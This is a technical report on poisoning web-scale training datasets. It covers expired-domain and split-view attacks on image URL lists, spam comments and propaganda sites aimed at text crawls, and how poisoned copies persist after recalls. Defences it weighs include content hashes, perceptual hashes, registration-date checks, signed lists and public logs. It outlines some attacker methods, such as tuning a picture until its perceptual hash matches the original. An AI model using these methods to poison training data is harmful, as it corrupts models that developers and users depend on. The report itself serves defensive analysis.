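Even so, comments could reach more documents than an attack on Wikipedia. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so poisoning 6.5% of its articles would affect about 0.004% of the dataset. Comments could affect 0.13%, but only if an attacker commented on every page with a comment system, which nobody could do in practice.

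Graf and colleagues suggest that developers compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat pages with new comments as riskier. This would work much like Wikipedia's holding period. If a developer kept only comments that appeared in two monthly releases in a row, an attacker's comment would have to stay online for weeks instead of only during one crawler visit. The rule would also discard recent genuine comments and any page the crawler visited only once. A developer who can do without comments could remove them all during text extraction.

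### Propaganda on sites its publishers own

People who publish on their own websites don't have these timing problems. No moderator removes their text, and they can leave it online until the crawler comes. If a page had a 30% chance of appearing in each monthly release, independently of the other releases, it would have a 99% chance of appearing in at least one within a year.

The Pravda network, a group of hundreds of imitation news sites that spread Russian propaganda, is a likely real example. Some observers think its operators want to influence chatbots as well as readers. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains he associated with the network. He counted 879,992 documents from these domains in 2020 and 1,966,501 in 2024.

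These numbers probably overstate the network's presence by a wide margin. "Pravda" means "truth" and is also the name of ordinary newspapers. More than two thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and some dated from as early as 2013, which suggests the count includes those newspapers. Brandizzi classified only about 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda, using a model that compared them with typical propaganda phrases. If the same share applied in 2024, that year's total would be about 53,000. The count also comes from a single blog post, and he left out English text because he lacked the computing power.

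But 53,000 documents is still about 200 times the 250 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor, and the publishers did not have to time anything to get them into the crawl. Brandizzi also found 28,918 documents from the listed domains that had got past the filters in Nemotron, a training dataset that the chip company NVIDIA filtered for quality. There were 30 per million documents in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part. He took this as a sign that filters miss subtle propaganda, though well-edited newspaper articles in the count would produce the same pattern.

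## What happens to poisoned copies after control ends

How long an attacker controls a host limits how many clients receive a poisoned image, but not how long they keep it. Suppose the attacker who bought the orchard's domain lets it lapse after a year. New clients then get an error, or whatever a later owner of the domain serves. But the university laboratory that downloaded the listed images during that year still has the wrong picture filed under "red apple on a branch", and will train on that picture every time it uses its copy.

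Poisoned copies can stay in use much longer than the attacker controls the hosts. At 10 downloads a month, an attacker who controls hosts in LAION-400M for 15 days poisons five downloads on average. If those five clients each keep their copy for three years, the copies are in use for a combined 15 years. The three years are an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured how long clients keep their copies.

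### How one poisoned copy becomes many

Downloading the contents of a large list takes days and a lot of storage, so a company has good reason to do it once and share the copy with every team. An attacker who controls a host during that download can therefore pass poisoned data to all the teams, including some that start work years later and don't know when the download took place.

Public uploads can spread poison much further. The copy of Conceptual 12M on Hugging Face that includes the images gives everyone the files its uploader received. Nothing suggests that this copy is poisoned, but if an attacker had controlled some of the hosts when the uploader fetched the images, every later user would get the attacker's pictures. In effect, the uploader has turned a URL-list dataset into a snapshot dataset. An attacker who controls a host for 15 days within a year has about a 4% chance of being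 in control when the uploader downloads from it. The chance is the same for any other named client, but the attacker gains far more from poisoning the uploader's copy.

A subset of a poisoned dataset may also pass on the poison, depending on how its maker distributes it. Carlini and colleagues say that two collections, LAION-Aesthetics and the Public Multimodal Dataset, come almost entirely from LAION-2B-en. If the maker of a subset publishes only addresses, its users download every image again, so they are exposed to whoever controls the hosts then, but not to an attacker who has already lost control. If the maker instead copies image files that were already downloaded, the subset includes any poisoned images among them.

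How the maker selects the subset also affects how many poisoned images remain. A random 1% sample of a copy with 1,000 poisoned images will contain about ten of them, probably too few for most attacks, but selecting by topic can keep them all. If the attacker replaced 1,000 pictures with captions about apples, and someone extracts the 4 million images whose captions mention food, the subset will contain all 1,000 despite being about a hundredth the size of LAION-400M.

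Repackaged copies can also lose warnings about the data. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, says that derived datasets lose documentation that came with the original. A maintainer's notice about a hijacked host could easily be lost too.

### Old snapshots and the datasets built from them

An editor who corrects a Wikipedia article cleans the next snapshot but not the previous ones. Researchers have good reasons to keep using old snapshots, such as reproducing an earlier result on the same text.

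Smaller datasets built from Wikipedia can preserve old text even longer, because their users may never look at the dump the text came from. Carlini and colleagues mention WikiQA, a question-answering dataset with over 30,000 downloads, and WikiBio, a collection of biographies with over 19,000. Neither is known to contain poison, but if their makers had collected a false passage, correcting it later on Wikipedia would not have removed it from the datasets.

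Web archives can bring even older material into a new dataset. According to Hong and colleagues, the makers of CommonPool took its image addresses and captions from Common Crawl snapshots dated 2014 to 2022, then downloaded the images for a release in 2023. A caption in CommonPool may therefore come from a page crawled nine years before the release. An attacker who controlled a page only while the crawler visited could have written a caption that is still on the list today, which someone who bought the domain later could not do. But to pair that caption with a particular picture, the attacker would also need to control the image's address when each client fetches it.

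### How far recalls reach

There appears to be no public case of a maintainer recalling a web-scale dataset because of poisoning. The recalls described here concern illegal or private content, but they are still useful evidence because a maintainer who discovered poison would also have to reach people who already have copies.

The largest recall began on 19 December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links in LAION-5B to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) wrote in its announcement of the cleaned version that it had withdrawn the dataset and all the derivatives it knew of and could access. It also asked everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspected material.

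That was difficult without a list of what to remove, and publishing such a list would have directed people to illegal images. LAION solved this more than eight months later by releasing Re-LAION-5B. Anyone with an old copy can delete every image whose address is not in the new list. LAION also left out tens of millions of other links, so comparing the two lists does not reveal which links led to illegal material. This method also works for subsets and other derivatives if their makers kept the addresses.

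LAION removed 2,236 links that matched records from Thiel and two child-protection organisations. It estimates that about 1,228 were already dead when Thiel made his report. An image can't be downloaded from a dead link, so for more than half of these links the recall probably mattered only to people who already had copies. LAION does not report how many of those people acted on it. In August 2024 it was still urging laboratories that used the old dataset to switch.

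The recall had even less direct effect on trained models. The Stanford report recommended that developers stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). PetaPixel adds that Runway, which had worked on Stable Diffusion, had recently removed version 1.5 of the model from Hugging Face. Whatever its reason, Runway removed it more than half a year after the report, and anyone who had already downloaded the model still had it.

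Researchers have followed some earlier withdrawals for longer. DukeMTMC, surveillance video that researchers recorded on the Duke University campus without people's consent, went offline in June 2019. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that the dataset and its derivatives were still free to download the following year and researchers were still publishing work based on them. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) summarises a study of DukeMTMC and two other withdrawn image datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images. The study found that within months of the withdrawals, published papers had used the datasets hundreds of times, and copies remained available on file-sharing sites.

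Microsoft removed the face recognition dataset MS-Celeb-1M from its website in June 2019, but a group at Imperial College London still offered a cleaned version for a research competition. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) used that version, with the stated aim of working with a large, realistic dataset, and also described Microsoft's withdrawal of the original.

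Use seems to decline eventually. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on GitHub that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count. But a GitHub search for the dataset's name can't find private code and could miss projects that use a derivative under another name.

It is unclear whether a recall for poisoning would work better. People who kept the face datasets still found them useful, but nobody wants poisoned images, so clients who heard about the poison would probably remove it sooner. The bigger problem is that they might never hear about it, because somebody has to discover it first. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, report that Thiel identified the illegal images with hash-based detection, which compares files with fingerprints of known material, and other computational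 techniques. A new picture of a dog under a caption about apples wouldn't match any of those fingerprints, and to a person it looks like one of the many ordinary errors in web data.

### Content that disappears from the web but not from copies

Website owners also remove content without any recall. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues tried to download the smallest edition of CommonPool, and 21.4% of its 12.8 million image addresses failed. All 12.8 million had worked around March 2023, when the dataset's makers downloaded the images. If the failures accumulated steadily, about 1% of the remaining images disappeared each month. Some of the failures, however, may have come from the team's own server or connection.

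About 35% of the failures were dead links, and in another 19% the host refused access. The list still contained the captions and other data for the missing images, and clients who had downloaded the images earlier could still have them. Hong and colleagues were concerned about privacy, because people who take down a photograph of themselves cannot remove it from those earlier copies. Likewise, an owner who recovers a hijacked subdomain and deletes the attacker's pictures protects only clients who download the images afterwards.

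### Removing poison later

The most obvious remedy is to delete the whole copy and download it again once the attacker has lost the hosts. This removes the old poison, but the client loses every image that has since gone offline. For the small edition of CommonPool, that was about a fifth of the images after two years. Downloading again also exposes the client to anyone who has taken over other listed hosts in the meantime.

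The client must also download the dataset from scratch, because running img2dataset again on a partly complete copy fetches only the missing shards and leaves the poisoned images in place. Filling gaps in the new copy with images from the old one would restore the poisoned images if the attacker's domain has lapsed, because its URLs would be among those that fail.

Removing duplicates helps only if the client compares the images themselves. According to Hong, Kohno and colleagues, the makers of CommonPool removed exact repeats of an address and its text, along with images that might overlap with their test sets. Those steps would not remove a thousand copies of one picture if each had a different address and caption.

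Filtering the downloaded pictures again might catch more poisoned copies. DataComp's standard filter keeps the 30% of CommonPool whose images best match their captions, and a picture of a dog would probably score badly with the caption "red apple on a branch". An attacker who expects this could choose or alter a picture so that it scores well.

Filters can also miss content they are meant to remove. Hong, Kohno and colleagues found many images from sexually explicit websites in CommonPool even after the explicit-content and caption filters had run. LAION concluded from its recall that current filters are not reliable enough on their own to keep illegal images out. Neither finding measures how well filters catch poison, and no published test seems to cover deliberately replaced images in these datasets. For text, the closest figure comes from Dolma 3, whose filters let through 5.5% of pages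 with planted comments.

A published removal list would probably work best. It could be much simpler than LAION's, because the maintainer could openly name the attacker's domain and ask clients to delete everything from it. Clients who fetched the images before the attack would lose some good pictures, but losing a few thousand out of hundreds of millions would hardly matter. The difficulty is finding out which hosts to list. LAION was able to compare its records with 16.2 million fingerprints of known illegal images and links collected by child-protection organisations. Nobody appears to keep a similar collection for poisoned images.

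None of these methods repairs a model that has already been trained on the poisoned copy. The developer can retrain it on clean data, but this is expensive. Hong and colleagues point out that models trained on earlier downloads of CommonPool may retain the content of images that have since gone offline.

### Why clients often can't tell whether they have the poison

Suppose a maintainer announces that an attacker controlled one listed host from 3 to 18 March 2024. A client that recorded when it fetched each image can check whether it fetched any from that host between those dates. If the client knows only that it downloaded the images sometime in 2024, there is about a 4% chance that any given image from that host came from the attacker, and the client has no way to find out which ones did.

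A client may not be able to tell from a download's start date whether it fetched a particular picture while the attacker controlled the host, because a large download can last for weeks. File dates are also unreliable, since moving files to another disk can change them. A client that has merged several copies of a dataset may have pictures from the same host that it fetched in different years.

Downloading from the same address again rarely shows whether a saved copy was poisoned. If the address now returns an error, the client has nothing to compare the copy with. If it returns a different picture, the change may be harmless, as it probably was for most of the 183 million LAION-400M images that Carlini and colleagues counted as modified. Web archives help only occasionally. When Hong and colleagues looked up 1,000 of the failed CommonPool addresses in the Wayback Machine, a public archive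 of old web pages, they found records for only 21.3%. If the copy matched a hash of the original image, that would show it was unaltered, whenever it was downloaded.

Without hashes or fetch times, the client can still delete everything from the affected host if it kept the addresses. This is not possible with a repackaged copy that contains only pictures and captions, because the addresses are missing.

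The client also has to know when the attacker's control began. For an expired domain, the public registration record usually gives the date of the new registration, so a copy completed before that date can't contain the new holder's pictures. A hijacked subdomain leaves no such date because the domain keeps the same owner. Frieß and colleagues could date the hijacks they found only because they had downloaded the sites' pages every week, which few maintainers or clients are likely to do for millions of image hosts.

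## Checking content hashes at download

A content hash is a short fingerprint of a file's exact bytes. If the maintainer publishes a hash of every original image, a client can check each image when it arrives and detect a replacement, regardless of when an attacker controlled the host. Carlini and colleagues recommended this defence against split-view poisoning to the maintainers of all ten lists they studied.

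### How the check works

For the orchard's photograph, the check would go like this:

1. In 2021, LAION's software downloads the photograph and puts it through SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number.
2. LAION publishes that number in its list, next to the photograph's address and caption.
3. In 2024, the university laboratory's downloader fetches whatever the address returns and computes the SHA-256 hash of that file.
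4. If the two numbers are the same, the downloader keeps the image. If they differ, it discards the image and its caption.

Changing a single byte of the file produces an unrelated SHA-256 hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash, so being able to read the published hash doesn't help the attacker.

Some lists and tools use MD5, an older hash function with known weaknesses. The practical attacks on MD5 create two new files with the same hash, so the attacker has to make both. The owner of a listed website could post the harmless file, wait for the maintainer to hash it, and then swap in the other one. Someone who buys the orchard's domain later would have to match the hash of a photograph they did not make, which remains impractical even with MD5. *Trainwreck* (2023), a paper on secretly damaging training data, overstates the danger to such a photograph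 when it warns that it may be easy to pad a poisoned file until its MD5 hash matches the original's. The paper recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 instead, and SHA-256 prevents both attacks.

The hashes take up little space. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so hashes for all 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B would need about 187 gigabytes. A downloaded copy of the dataset is 240 terabytes according to img2dataset, more than a thousand times as large.

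The check rejects every file except the one the maintainer hashed, so it also stops poisoned files that nobody has seen before. By contrast, the fingerprint matching that LAION used to clean LAION-5B could find only images that somebody had already reported.

### What the check does to the control window

Let *c* be the time at which the maintainer computed the hash. As before, the attacker controls the address from *a* to *b*, and a client fetches the image at time *f*. Without the check, the attacker needs control only at *f*. With it, an attacker who holds the address without a break needs

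*a* ≤ *c* and *f* ≤ *b*.

The host must serve the same malicious file both when the maintainer hashes the file and when the client downloads it.

If the maintainer hashes each image while indexing it, *c* equals the indexing time *t*. Split-view poisoning starts after indexing, so *a* is later than *t* and the first condition fails. An attacker who registers the orchard's domain the next day and renews it for ten years can't get any changed images past the check, but can make the orchard's images disappear from new copies of the dataset.

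An attacker who already controls the address at time *c* can pass the check, because a matching hash proves only that the file is unchanged. But this attacker must keep control for longer than one who faces no check. LAION-5B was released two to seven months after filtering, and the attacker would have had to serve the same file all that time before the first outside client arrived. The malicious picture would also have had to pass the maintainer's filters.

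For the same reason, hashing a Wikipedia dump does not detect a false passage that was already in the article when the software copied it, so snapshots need the timing defences instead. Hash checking also requires the client to have the genuine list, since anyone who can rewrite the list can change the hashes in it. Signed lists and public logs address that problem.

### Why the date of the hash matters

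A maintainer who publishes a list without hashes can add them later by downloading all the images again. The hashes will then match whatever the addresses returned that day. If an attacker bought the orchard's domain in 2023 and LAION computed its hashes from a new download in 2024, the attacker's picture would have a valid hash. A client who received the original photograph in 2022 and checked it against the new hash would see a mismatch and discard it.

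Late hashes still block every attack that starts after *c*. The remaining danger comes from addresses that changed owners between *t* and *c*.

LAION-400M seems to have such a gap. According to Carlini and colleagues, the original files are gone and only the CLIP vectors computed from them remain. Unless LAION hashed the files before deleting them, the SHA-256 hashes it now publishes must come from a later download. When Carlini's team downloaded the list in April 2022, about five months after its release, 175 million images fell below their threshold for similarity to the original. A check against hashes from that download would have accepted all 175 million files. Most were probably harmless, and many may not have changed. The count rose by only 8 million over the next four months, which suggests that much of the difference came from how the two teams processed the images.

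A maintainer in this position could compare each new download with the stored vector and publish a hash only if the two are very close. This would exclude an obvious replacement, but perhaps not one designed to match the vector. The maintainer would publish no hash for an address that returns an error when the hashes are made, and clients should discard any image without a hash. Otherwise an attacker could buy a domain that was dead at that time and serve anything from it.

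Even hashes from the maintainer's first download can be much newer than the captions. CommonPool's captions come from web pages crawled as early as 2014, but its makers downloaded and hashed the images around March 2023. If an attacker took over an address in 2020 and still held it when the images were downloaded, CommonPool pairs an old caption with a hash of the attacker's picture. Its makers could not have noticed the change because they had never seen the earlier picture.

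### A hash of the address and caption

A column called "hash" doesn't always contain a hash of the image. LAION released one version of LAION-5B with hashes computed from the text of each image's address and caption. These hashes can help match rows between files, but they can't be used to detect a replaced image, because the address and caption stay the same when an attacker replaces it.

Users can easily confuse a text hash with an image hash. In July 2023, a user asked on the Hugging Face page of a LAION-5B subset how to check the hash in its metadata, and the thread shows no answer (qqlu1992, 2023, *hash in the metadata*). If that was the text hash, there was nothing to check the images against.

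The length of a column's values is a quick first test of whether they are SHA-256 hashes of the images. A SHA-256 hash usually appears as 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The identifiers in CommonPool are also hashes, but they have only 128 bits, or 32 characters, so they can't be the images' SHA-256 hashes. A client can then download a few dozen images, compute their hashes and compare them with the column. If none of them matches, the column probably describes something else.

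### How many good images the check discards

Strict checking rejects many usable images because most changes to images on the web aren't malicious. Carlini and colleagues measured this loss on CC-3M, for which they had the original files, first downloaded in 2018. They downloaded images from the same addresses again in 2023 and compared the hashes.

| CC-3M images | Millions | Share of the original set |
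|---|---:|---:|
| In the 2018 download | 3.3 | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 | 88% |
| Online, with a matching hash | 1.1 | 33% |
| Online, with a different hash | 1.8 | 55% |

A client that downloaded CC-3M in 2023 would have lost 0.4 million images even without checking hashes. A strict hash check would have removed another 1.8 million, or 62% of the images the client received.

Very few of those 1.8 million changed images were likely to be malicious, since the team had searched CC-3M for signs of an attack and found only one suspicious domain, the squatter's. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of about 2,600 of the list's images, so the strict check discards nearly 700 changed images for each one the attacker could replace.

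Hashes usually fail to match because a website has reprocessed its pictures. It may have resized, cropped or re-encoded them (saved them in a different format or at a different level of compression). Sometimes an owner uploads a sharper version. A person might not notice the change, but the bytes are different, so the hash is too. Some image services also send different formats to different browsers, so even two downloads on the same day may not match.

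If CC-3M lost matching images at a constant proportional rate, about 20% of the remaining matches disappeared each year. A client downloading from a one-year-old list would then keep about 80% of the images. This estimate is rough at best, because it rests on two measurements of one list, five years apart. Other lists may well lose images faster. About 21% of the addresses in the smallest edition of CommonPool had failed after two years, compared with 12% of CC-3M's after five, and failed addresses are only part of the loss.

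Losing two thirds of a very large list might be tolerable, since developers already discard most of the pairs they download. DataComp-1B, a selection from CommonPool, has 1.4 billion pairs. If a third of them still matched, about 470 million would be left, more than in LAION-400M. But the check removes pairs regardless of their quality, and it probably keeps a larger share of pairs from websites that nobody has updated for years.

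None of this applies when publishers store fixed files. *Public Battery Field Data* (2026) collected 37 public releases of battery measurements and compared 5,935 files, plus 109 files inside archives, with checksums published by the hosts, and all of them matched. Where a host had published no checksum, the researchers recorded their own, which lets later users confirm that they have the same version but not that it was the original one. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a collection of photographs for detecting dog waste, uses storage systems in which a file's identifier comes from a hash of its contents, so a changed file gets a new identifier. Ordinary web addresses aren't tied to the content in this way, and a maintainer who doesn't store the images can't change that.

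### Perceptual hashes and other compromises

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint designed to stay the same when an image changes only slightly. A typical method shrinks the picture, removes the colour and records the coarse pattern of light and dark. Compressing or resizing the orchard's photograph hardly affects that pattern. The client accepts an image if its fingerprint matches the published one or differs from it by only a few bits. A heavily cropped image may still fail this check.

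COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes made with pHash. A client using them can keep many of the images that SHA-256 would reject and still catch a careless replacement, such as the squatter's advertisement. But according to Carlini and colleagues, they would not meaningfully prevent poisoning, because an attacker can alter a malicious picture until its perceptual hash matches the original image's.

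A perceptual hash tolerates small changes because it ignores most of the detail in a picture. This also makes it weak, because many different pictures share each hash. The attacker knows the method and can read the target hash in the list, so they can make a small alteration to their picture, measure whether its hash is closer to the target, and repeat. They can't measure progress this way with SHA-256, because even a file almost identical to the original has a hash no closer to the original's than any other file's.

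It's unclear how much work this would add for an attacker. To pair the same picture with 1,000 captions, as in the training experiment, the attacker would need up to 1,000 versions of it, each altered to match a different original, and the alterations might weaken the poison. Carlini and colleagues did not test this, and they list the strength of such looser checks as a question for further research. Until that is known, a client should assume that a skilled attacker who controls a domain for a year can still poison downloads for most of that year.

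Another compromise is to keep SHA-256 but discard a mismatched image only if its domain was registered after the dataset was indexed. Carlini and colleagues used this combination to search for past attacks. On CC-3M it would have kept nearly all of the 1.8 million changed images while removing most replacements on re-registered domains. It would miss hijacked subdomains, abandoned buckets, reused account names and changes by a website's original owner, because the domain's registration stays the same in all those cases. A client mainly worried about expired domains might accept these gaps.

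### Which lists publish content hashes

When Carlini and colleagues began their study, only the two smallest of the ten lists had cryptographic hashes of their images. Six more added SHA-256 hashes after the team contacted their maintainers.

| Dataset | Before the warning | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig | Cryptographic hashes, added in version 1.2 | No change reported |
| FaceScrub | Cryptographic hashes | No change reported |
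| CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and LAION-400M | None | SHA-256 |
| LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi and LAION-1B-nolang | Hashes of address and caption only | SHA-256 |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hashes | No change reported |
| VGG Face | None | No change reported |

The team also published its own backup of hashes for the lists where it had the original data or something close to it.

Among newer lists, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC were released in 2023 without cryptographic hashes. But CommonPool, released in April 2023, includes a hash for each image, as Hong and colleagues note. Its makers said they chose SHA-256 because of the risk of poisoned downloads. There seems to be no survey of the lists released in 2025 and 2026, so a client has to look for a hash column in each one and test that column.

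### Whether anyone checks them

Published hashes protect only clients whose software compares them with the downloaded files. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes but no official downloader, so people wrote their own. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found that only one of the six could verify the hashes in each case. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while the PubFig script required users to run a second program.

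Most clients download the larger lists with img2dataset, to which Carlini and colleagues added an option to verify SHA-256 hashes during the download. The option is still off by default in version 1.47.0, according to the documentation current in October 2026. To turn it on, the client has to specify the hash type and the column that contains the hashes. The documentation recommends it to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good. Its example for LAION-5B uses MD5.

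By default, img2dataset computes the SHA-256 hash of every file it downloads and stores it with the image's other metadata, but this setting doesn't compare the hash with anything. Someone who sees the hashes in the finished copy might wrongly conclude that the tool has verified the images.

The stored hashes still make a later check possible. By default the tool resizes every picture to 256 by 256 pixels and re-encodes it, so the saved image would never match the published hash, but the stored hash is computed from the file as it arrived. If the university laboratory kept this metadata, it could compare its hashes with the maintainer's years later and find the attacker's picture without contacting any host. Copies made with older versions may have only MD5 hashes. *Easily turn a set of image urls to an image dataset*, an earlier description of the tool, lists MD5 as the default. A client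 with such a copy needs a list that also includes MD5 hashes.

CommonPool's download script runs img2dataset. The instructions in mlfoundations' *DataComp* (2023) don't mention verifying hashes, so anyone downloading the dataset should check the script's code to see whether it turns on hash verification.

Nobody appears to have measured how many clients verify hashes. A request log like the one Carlini and colleagues kept can't be used to measure this, because a downloader sends the same request whether or not it checks the result. In the earlier model, if a share *v* of clients verify original hashes, the rate of downloads the attacker can poison falls from *λ* to *λ*(1 − *v*). The table uses the rate for LAION-400M, 10 downloads a month, and treats each download as instantaneous.

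| Share of clients that verify | Control needed for a 95% chance of one victim | Chance of a victim in 15 days | Average victims in a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 9 days | 99% | 120 |
| 50% | 18 days | 92% | 60 |
| 90% | 90 days | 39% | 12 |
| 100% | Impossible | 0% | 0 |

Even if nine in ten clients verified the hashes, someone who registered an expired domain for a year would still reach about a dozen clients that didn't. A short hijack would become much less reliable. A client that verifies the hashes gets the same protection whether or not others do.

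### The reviewers' objection

The programme committee of the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper by Carlini and colleagues, mainly for its measurements and its demonstration that poisoning is practical. But the reviewers complained that split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity protection is missing. They thought the paper neither broke an existing defence nor revealed a weakness that researchers had overlooked, as an attack paper should do one or the other.

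Carlini and colleagues accepted the premise but replied that the lack of this protection was the overlooked weakness, since every large dataset of the past decade lacked it, including three released after they first published their warning. They compared this to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a website's input fields. A complete defence exists, but the attack still matters because programmers don't always use it.

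"Every" was a slight exaggeration by then, because CommonPool already had hashes, which its makers had added in response to the paper. Otherwise the evidence supports the reply. The reviewers are right that the attack reveals no flaw in hashing, but they treat the check as a routine precaution that maintainers had neglected. It is routine for software downloads, where any changed byte is suspicious, but CC-3M's users would have lost two thirds of the original set if they had applied it to pictures on other people's websites. Carlini and colleagues also make this point in their reply, and report that LAION-400M's makers kept the hashes optional because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

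## Provenance records and mirrored copies

A strict hash check rejects any file that has changed, including many good images. A client who can't accept that loss can instead use records of who held the address, and when, to check whether it has changed hands. The client can also avoid the original hosts by downloading from a stored copy.

### Records that reveal a new holder

Four records help to show a change of control:

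- the time *t* at which the maintainer indexed the address
- the time *f* at which the client fetched the image
- the date *r* on which the domain's current registration began
- the DNS history, which shows where the host's name pointed over the years

The simplest rule is to drop every address for which *r* is later than *t*. Suppose a maintainer indexed an image in November 2021. A client looks up the domain in 2024 and finds that its current registration began in August 2022. The person who registered it then may have no connection to the original image, so the client drops the address, whatever it now returns. Ordinary renewals don't trigger the rule, because they don't change the original registration date.

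The rule requires fairly few lookups, since one covers every image on a domain and LAION-400M averages about 73 images per domain. If the maintainer gives only a range of indexing dates, the client should use the earliest, which for LAION-5B would be September 2021. Using the latest date would let through a domain that changed hands after the maintainer indexed its images but before the indexing finished.

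Keeping images from an old copy because they were fetched before *r*, the domain's latest registration date, is risky because the public record doesn't show earlier registrations. Suppose an attacker registered the domain in August 2022 and let it lapse a year later, and someone else registered it in January 2024. A copy made in March 2023 contains the attacker's images, but the record shows only the 2024 date. The DNS history would reveal the earlier gap if anyone had kept it.

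### Where the registration date misleads

The rule wrongly rejects images whose owner let a domain lapse and then registered it again, as happened with two of the domains that Carlini and colleagues examined in their search for past attacks on CC-3M. Many registration records hide the owner's name, so a client often can't tell such an owner from a stranger. The client loses only some good images by this mistake, and it can still accept those that the owner put back unchanged if it checks that their content hashes match.

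Wrongly accepted images are more dangerous. If an attacker takes over the orchard's abandoned cloud storage, the orchard's domain keeps its old registration date and passes the test. The DNS history doesn't help, because the record points to the same storage name before, during and after the hijack. The only sign may be a period when the storage was missing, and somebody has to request a file during that time to notice.

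The rule also misses many names that registrars sell before deletion, since these usually keep their original creation date. The DNS history might show that such a name moved to new servers, but names also move when their owners change hosting companies. Nobody seems to have measured how many good images a client would lose by dropping every host that moved.

### Signed lists and public logs

These checks are useless if an attacker can rewrite the list, including its dates and hashes. A digital signature prevents this in the simplest case. The maintainer signs the list with a private key, and the client verifies the signature with the public key. Someone who takes over the maintainer's account on a dataset hub can upload a different list but can't sign it with the maintainer's key, so a client that already has the right public key can detect the change.

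A signature doesn't stop a dishonest maintainer, or a thief who has the key, from signing two different lists and sending one only to a chosen victim. Carlini and colleagues assume in their main defences that maintainers are honest. To relax that assumption, they propose publishing the addresses, captions and hashes in a system modelled on certificate transparency, which records website certificates in public logs.

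Such logs rely on a Merkle tree. For a URL list, it could work as follows:

1. The maintainer hashes each row of the list, including the address, the caption and the image's content hash.
2. The maintainer hashes these results in pairs, then hashes the new results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains.
3. The maintainer publishes the root in a log that only accepts additions.
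4. Each client computes the root of the list it received and compares it with the one in the log.

Changing one letter of one caption changes the root. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a similar scheme for a dataset of sound recordings. The training software checks the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match. A client of a URL list can't apply that rule to the images, because some of them will have disappeared. It can still check the whole list against the root, and then each downloaded image against the hash in its row.

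Someone who uses only a few rows doesn't need the whole list to check them. An inclusion proof supplies the hashes needed to connect one row to the root. For LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion rows, each proof contains 33 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

The log's operator could also cheat by showing different logs to different people. To prevent this, the operator signs each state of the log and provides consistency proofs, which show that a later state still contains everything in an earlier one. *VCT* (2026), a paper on verifiable records of chatbot conversations, treats two signed states that can't belong to the same history as a sign that the operator has given conflicting accounts. Observers have to compare the states they received to find such a conflict. For website certificates, auditors make this comparison, and *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native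 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes how they also check that promised entries appear in the log on time.

A working log shows that every client who checks has received the same list and that the maintainer has not quietly rewritten an old version, but not that the content is benign. If an attacker already controlled the orchard's address when the maintainer hashed the image, the log will preserve the hash of the attacker's image. If the rows contain no content hashes, split-view poisoning works as before, because the attacker doesn't need to change the list.

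Logs could also help after the download. In the design of *Atlas* (2025), software signs a record of each dataset and each change to it, and links the records of successive stages. If the maker of a LAION subset kept such records, users could trace its images back to the original list and check whether a warning about a hijacked host applied to the subset.

Most of the practical work so far concerns models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for signing models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes signing models with a public log and names datasets as a later goal. SciPy's *From Model to Trust* (2025), a conference talk abstract, extends the OpenSSF method to datasets. No large URL list appears to use a public log yet.

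### Content credentials on dataset files

A content credential is a signed record of a file's origin and history, in a format defined by the standards body C2PA. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to use content credentials for datasets. Most dataset formats don't support embedded credentials, so the maintainer stores the credential in a separate file. One credential can cover a single dataset file or a collection of files. For a collection, it lists each file's address and hash.

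A provenance credential for a URL list amounts to a signed list with content hashes, and it has the same strengths and drawbacks. Resizing an image still changes its hash, so it no longer matches the list. The credential can include a time-stamp from an independent authority, which would help a client tell whether the maintainer made the hashes soon after indexing or years later.

According to C2PA (2025), credentials establish that nobody has tampered with the recorded history and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, but not that the history is true. A replacement picture could therefore carry a valid credential. The client could detect the replacement only if it knew who signed the original, which lists such as LAION-400M don't record.

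### Taking the original host out of the path

A mirror is a stored copy of the images on a host other than the original ones. Clients who download from it never contact the orchard's server, so an attacker who buys the orchard's domain afterwards can't reach them. If the mirror's maker fetches an image at time *m*, an attacker who took over the address after indexing gets a picture into the mirror only if

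*t* < *a* ≤ *m* ≤ *b*.

Everyone who uses the mirror gets the data it copied at time *m*, regardless of when they download it. An attacker who controls the host for one minute at *m* therefore affects all of them, while an attacker who gains control the day after *m* affects none, even if that control lasts ten years.

Mirroring a dataset while an attacker controls a domain that hosts some of its images can be worse than not mirroring it, because the mirror keeps serving the attacker's images after the domain lapses, when the original URLs return only errors. The mirror's maker should copy the images early or check them against hashes recorded at indexing. Copying early also preserves more of the dataset, since a hash check on CC-3M after five years would have left only a third of the original set.

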